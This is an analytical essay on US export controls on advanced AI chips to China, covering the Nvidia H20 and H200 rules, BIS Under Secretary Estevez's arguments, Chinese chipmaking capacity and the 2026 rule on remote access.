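The H20's density is well above 1.6, so another 32 points of TPP, a little over 1%, would have put it in the second group. It avoids the other part of that group because its density is under 3.2. Switching off cores helps keep the density down because it lowers the TPP without reducing the die area. Nvidia would have had to notify BIS if it had built a chip with the same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less. As it was, Nvidia could ship the H20 to China without a licence or a notification.

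The 2023 test forced Nvidia to cut computing power far more than the 2022 test had. The A800 had the same computing power as the A100, while the H20 has about 15% of the H100's. That makes the H20 a poor chip for training large models. But running a trained model, known as inference, depends heavily on how fast the chip can read from memory, and the 2023 test had no limit on memory. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as optimised for memory bandwidth and inference. BIS had also stopped limiting link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100's.

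### Whose warning?

On December 2, 2023, a few weeks after Nvidia announced the H20, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. In *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, Martin (2023) reported that she singled out Nvidia and told companies that if they redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that lets China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience were "a little cranky" with her over lost revenue, but told them national security mattered more.

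These words are Raimondo's, not Estevez's. Estevez ran the bureau that would have had to carry out the threat, which may be why people sometimes connect it with him. In his keynote to the bureau's conference four months later, he promised to revisit the chip controls "regularly" but did not mention Nvidia or redesigned chips. He also made no such threat at CNAS in 2022 or CSIS in 2025. He may have made one in a hearing or an interview, but the tone would have been unlike him. At CSIS he treated the gap in the 2022 rule as the bureau's error, said he had no problem with companies that disliked his decisions, and added, "I want Nvidia to be successful."

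Nvidia responded to Raimondo that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working on products that complied with them. Later that month, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia could sell some AI chips to China, but not the most advanced ones.

### The very next day

BIS took about a year to restrict the A800. It never restricted the H20 while Raimondo and Estevez were in office, though they had more than 13 months after her speech to do so. It could have done so quickly by telling Nvidia directly that the chip needed a licence, as it had with the A100 and H100. The second Trump administration did this in April 2025.

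The best defence of the delay is that the Biden administration meant to allow chips like the H20. Raimondo's threat was about chips that would let China do AI, and her later remark suggests she meant the most powerful ones. If so, Nvidia had respected the limit BIS set, and there was nothing to punish. This policy is reasonable, but it conflicts with what Raimondo said at the forum, where she objected to companies designing chips around a limit at all.

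Delays also give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. BIS cited this risk to explain why it had not given exporters six months' notice of the 2022 rule. The Congressional Research Service says the bureau's slow process can signal that a control is coming. Antitrust terms that China set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the US government had assured the company it would grant licences. BIS approved sales in August on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said this arrangement might violate the constitutional ban on export taxes and a law that bars BIS from charging for licences. The administration later also allowed sales of the much stronger H200.

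Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* reported that twenty national security experts, including Matt Pottinger, called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". Nvidia replied that the chip would not improve anyone's military. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued that the government should compare exported chips with what Chinese companies can already make, instead of with better American chips.

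Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, used nearly the same standard to defend the sales. He said the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers kept buying American chips. Either version of the standard would replace a fixed limit with one that rose as Chinese chips improved. The two men disagreed about whether the H20 fell under that limit.

In May 2025, after the US restricted the H20, Nvidia said it would develop another chip for China, the B30, which would use more ordinary memory instead of the H20's high-bandwidth memory.

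### The December 2024 rule

BIS acted on high-bandwidth memory during Estevez's tenure, but the action hardly affected Nvidia. On December 2, 2024, it issued another large rule, which focused on China's ability to make its own chips and left the TPP and density limits for finished chips unchanged.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, with thousands of connections running through it. It supplies data much faster than ordinary memory, and an AI processor without it spends much of its time waiting for data. The rule cut off sales to China of a generation called HBM2E and all newer ones. According to CSIS, Chinese companies had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on memory from Samsung. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 91% of the world market in 2023, so BIS used the foreign direct product rule to restrict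 their sales.

The H20 contains HBM3, a newer generation of memory than HBM2E, and Nvidia could still sell the chip to China for another four months. The rule therefore stopped Huawei from buying the memory for its own processors but let Chinese companies competing with it for computing power buy the same kind of memory inside an Nvidia chip. This was consistent with a policy of holding back Chinese chipmaking, though it did little about chips redesigned to fall under the limits.

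Estevez told CSIS he had watched Chinese factories that could not buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. The new rule's sections on tools were a response to this. Multi-patterning is slow and wastes many chips, but a subsidised factory can tolerate that. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had used it to make the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone in 2023. "The adversary has a vote," Estevez said. The rule covered more of the tools that factories use for multi-patterning, including some used in both older and advanced production. It also extended US control to many foreign-made tools, and CSIS notes that a single American chip in a machine could be enough to bring it under the rule.

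BIS also tried to fix a weakness in its factory-by-factory limits. CSIS describes two SMIC plants, one advanced and one for older chips, joined by a bridge with an automatic overhead track that carried wafers between them. The advanced plant could in effect use tools that suppliers could legally send to the older one. Under the rule, exporters were to treat such a physical link as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

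Finally, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including toolmakers, chip factories and investment firms. Estevez put the number of Chinese toolmakers at 120. As in 2022, the aim was to stop them from copying foreign machines. Until that month, at least one large toolmaker, AMEC, had been on a BIS list of trusted customers that could receive certain American goods without individual licences.

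As of September 2025, the bureau had still not added ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading China's effort to make its own high-bandwidth memory, to the Entity List, and the company could go on buying American chipmaking tools. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, it had recalculated the features of its memory chips so that they fell outside the October 2022 limits.

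## Estevez's case for the controls and the evidence

Chinese companies kept finding ways around the limits, as Estevez had expected. His case for the controls is that they would make China's military modernisation slower and more expensive. In a talk at Georgetown University while he was in office, excerpted in WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*, he called stopping that modernisation "pretty much an impossibility". He said China was a sovereign country and could modernise its forces, but not "with our stuff".

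### The argument

Estevez made the full argument at CSIS in January 2025. He said AI improves command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, and he expected the next generation of models to add to countries' cyber and biological capabilities. Building such models takes advanced chips, so a country that can't buy the chips, or the machines to make them, will get the models later. He called each control "a hurdle, a bump in the path", and argued that the delay is worth having only if the United States uses it to get further ahead. He said he sometimes felt he was "running down an alley throwing garbage cans behind me" but still had to run faster.

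In 2026 Estevez told The Wire China that the controls are good until China can produce something equivalent and pointless after that.

Between October 2022 and January 2025, Estevez went from refusing to balance trade against security to treating lost innovation as a security risk. The later position is consistent with an argument that depends on innovation, but it also makes a chipmaker's complaint about lost revenue a national security argument.

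Estevez made some of his replies to critics after leaving office. Since May 2025 he has worked with clients as a senior adviser, though not a lawyer, at Covington, a law firm that sells advice on export controls and foreign investment reviews. In January 2025, a questioner at CSIS asked him about the ethics of former bureau officials working for companies that want weaker controls. He answered that lawyers "earn a living from clients" and that this was fine. His public comments since then have mostly favoured keeping the controls.

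### Would China have done it anyway?

Estevez disputes critics' claim that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. He says Beijing had already decided to build one in 2015, when it published its Made in China 2025 plan. At CSIS, he and his interviewer, Gregory Allen, pointed to electric cars, where China caught up without any American export controls. Estevez also said the intelligence he read showed that nothing the United States did was speeding China up.

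The 2015 plan shows what the Chinese government wanted, but not what Chinese companies would have bought. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year. Chinese developers evidently preferred American chips while they could get them. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang had admitted Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year.

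The controls, together with Beijing's pressure on buyers, gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win. Estevez partly concedes this, saying that the controls probably made Chinese officials feel lucky to have started early, and that those officials "learned the playbook of chokepoints" from Washington. His claim that the controls have no link to China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is therefore too strong. But Huawei still needs chipmaking machines and memory to supply its customers, and the controls restrict both.

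One objection to the controls is that companies shut out of China will have less revenue to spend on research. Estevez answered The Wire China by quoting Raimondo's line that "Democracy is good for business", which hardly addresses the objection. He made a better case in January 2026, in comments to a trade publication that were summarised by Covington. He said "It's a big world out there" and argued that companies can sell to data centres in many other countries.

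This answer has held up for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that the company sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026, with few of those sales in China. The answer applies less well to American toolmakers, which sell to chip factories and benefit only indirectly from a new data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

Raimondo gave critics a line to quote in one of her last interviews as secretary, when she told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold back China was "a fool's errand". Asked about it at CSIS, Estevez said she meant that American investment in chipmaking was critical, not that the bureau's work was worthless. In 2026 he added that they both thought the controls would work only for a limited time. His reading is fair if "hold back" means "stop", but if it means "slow down", she was calling the bureau's own aim a fool's errand.

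### What happened to Chinese chipmaking

Critics saw the 7-nanometre processor that SMIC made for Huawei's 2023 phone as evidence that the controls had failed. At a House hearing on March 21, 2024, Michael McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had broken US export rules. "Potentially, yes," he said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. He would not say whether the bureau was investigating. He said that SMIC had acquired its tools before the October 2023 update to the controls, that its process wasted too many chips for any commercial company to sustain, and that the tools would "ossify over time".

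At CSIS ten months later, Allen gave figures to support this. Someone in touch with Huawei's supply chain had told him that SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month, and that only 20% of the chips worked as of November 2024. The bottleneck was American deposition and etching equipment. Allen concluded that "the alternative to American AI chips is no AI chips". Estevez agreed that the controls were working but was reluctant to boast, which he called "the road to oblivion".

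Allen's figures were second-hand and soon out of date. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a "conservative" estimate of 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC's most advanced lines by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. If both sources counted the same lines, capacity more than doubled in about a year. SemiAnalysis also thought China was on track to make more than enough processor dies for a large domestic market. These estimates are the best evidence against Estevez's prediction that SMIC's process would decay.

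Estevez was more accurate about efficiency. SMIC still gets far fewer good chips from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of production to a finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, because it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines.

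Memory is now a tighter limit than processors. Epoch AI estimates in a 2026 study that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, so Allen's "no AI chips" no longer holds. But the best of them, the Ascend 950, calculates at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for the year is 880,000 chips and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, also arrived at 4% for 2026, using assumptions it considered generous to Huawei, and expected 2% for 2027.

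Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This suggests that the memory controls of December 2024 were among the most effective that Estevez's bureau issued, but that they came late. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 430,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or foreign memory it smuggled in during 2025.

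Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. Estevez says this approach costs more and uses more power, which is the effect he wanted the controls to have.

### The gap between models

Estevez wanted to delay Chinese AI, and chips were only the means. On models the evidence for the controls is weaker.

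At CSIS, Allen said that the model DeepSeek had trained on H800s was competitive with Meta's in some respects. He also cited an interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive called the export controls his company's biggest challenge, ahead of money and staff. The executive had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness, and his complaint fits the shortage of chips, although DeepSeek still built a strong model.

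In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Estevez replied that this was more about running models than training them. The Wire China noted reports that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips for training.

Estimates of the overall gap between US and Chinese AI depend on how people measure it, and some compare test scores. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026),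 published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A US government testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, and said the gap was growing. The Decoder suspected the centre of a political agenda and pointed to independent measurements in which the gap had stayed about the same.

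Estimates of a 3% gap and a seven-month gap can both be right, since models released months apart may score within a few points of each other on the same test. Time is the better measure of Estevez's argument because he promised a delay. But a seven-month gap between models is small given a lead of three to four years in chips. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented, and better methods can make up for some missing hardware. In 2026 Estevez said his team had never expected "a huge gap" and had tried to keep the gap as big as they could.

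Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls. Signs emerged in November 2026 that the chip shortage was doing more harm. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba forecast slower cloud growth until 2028. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the American restrictions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, but also listed a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, among the causes. These measures all concern commercial models, so they provide little evidence about the Chinese military, which was Estevez's stated reason for the controls.

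### The H200 and the argument for dependence

American chipmakers also argue that selling to China keeps it dependent on US technology, an argument Estevez calls "specious". He says China's habit is to learn a technology, undercut the market and then dominate it, so American sales would last only until Chinese companies could do without them. He also thinks the phrase "American stack" is misleading when the top layer is a Chinese model, because the chips are then just the foundation of a Chinese stack.

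The second Trump administration instead loosened the controls on some chips. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a computing-power score (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

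The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

BIS explained the change only briefly, saying that it would secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. It did not explain how selling the chips would strengthen that leadership. The conditions on supply also weaken the revenue argument, because if chips are scarce enough that American buyers need protection, Nvidia can probably sell them outside China.

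Estevez said he would not have allowed the sales, because the H200 is "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". The figures support him, since the rule's ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the highest TPP threshold in the 2023 rule, 4,800. He recalled that after leaving office he and his colleagues met at Stanford to review their work, and named a loosening of the controls by Trump as one of the greatest risks.

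Few H200 chips went to China at first. In July 2026 Estevez's successor, Kessler, told a House committee that the quantity was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended October 25. Nvidia's interim chief executive said shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

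Beijing was also restricting the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent but required each company to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. This supports Estevez, because a government that limits imports this way doesn't intend to become dependent on them. Critics can answer that China learned this caution from the American controls, and Estevez's own remark about chokepoints supports their argument.

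### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Estevez thinks remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing time on controlled chips in another country, is a greater risk than smuggling. He told The Wire China that smuggling happens and that prosecutors were indicting people for it on the day Trump announced the H200 sales. But he doubted that "a little drip here, a little drip there" could supply the volume China needs.

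That was a reasonable description of 2024, when Epoch AI thought smugglers had probably moved tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips, compared with a million weaker ones sold legally. It may be out of date. A December 2026 commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, alleged that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in Chinese hands. At $40,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, that would be 250,000 chips. The commentary is weak evidence for such a large number, but even a fraction of that number would be too many to call a drip.

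Renting chips was simpler because it was legal. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same kind of chip in Malaysia. BIS kept this position throughout Estevez's time in office.

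His bureau tried to deal with it mainly through the AI diffusion rule, issued a week before he left. The rule set licensing terms for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips by Estevez's account, needed no licence. Vetted companies could buy far more, especially in countries that had an agreement with Washington, and the big American cloud companies had separate terms. In return, data centres had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access.

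The rule angered chip companies and many friendly governments, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Estevez "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors", but thought the method was sound and that critics were wrong to see the rule as a cap on sales. He worried less about chips being diverted from the Gulf states to China than about Chinese companies renting them in the Gulf. In 2026 he correctly pointed out that the rule was still on the books, though it remained there for only a few more months.

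In November 2026 BIS rescinded most of it and issued a narrower rule, which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The limit equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips it takes to train a leading model. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

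The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

Much of the urgency came from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department says it opened its investigation in 2024, while Estevez ran the bureau. If the suspicions are correct, his distinction between smuggling and remote access is less useful than it sounds, because a company can use the same data centre to rent out chips and to hide smuggling.

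The new rule addresses Estevez's concern about remote access but drops the controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, an unusual arrangement. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In January, Estevez had similarly predicted that Trump's deal with Xi would prevent significant changes to the controls in 2026.
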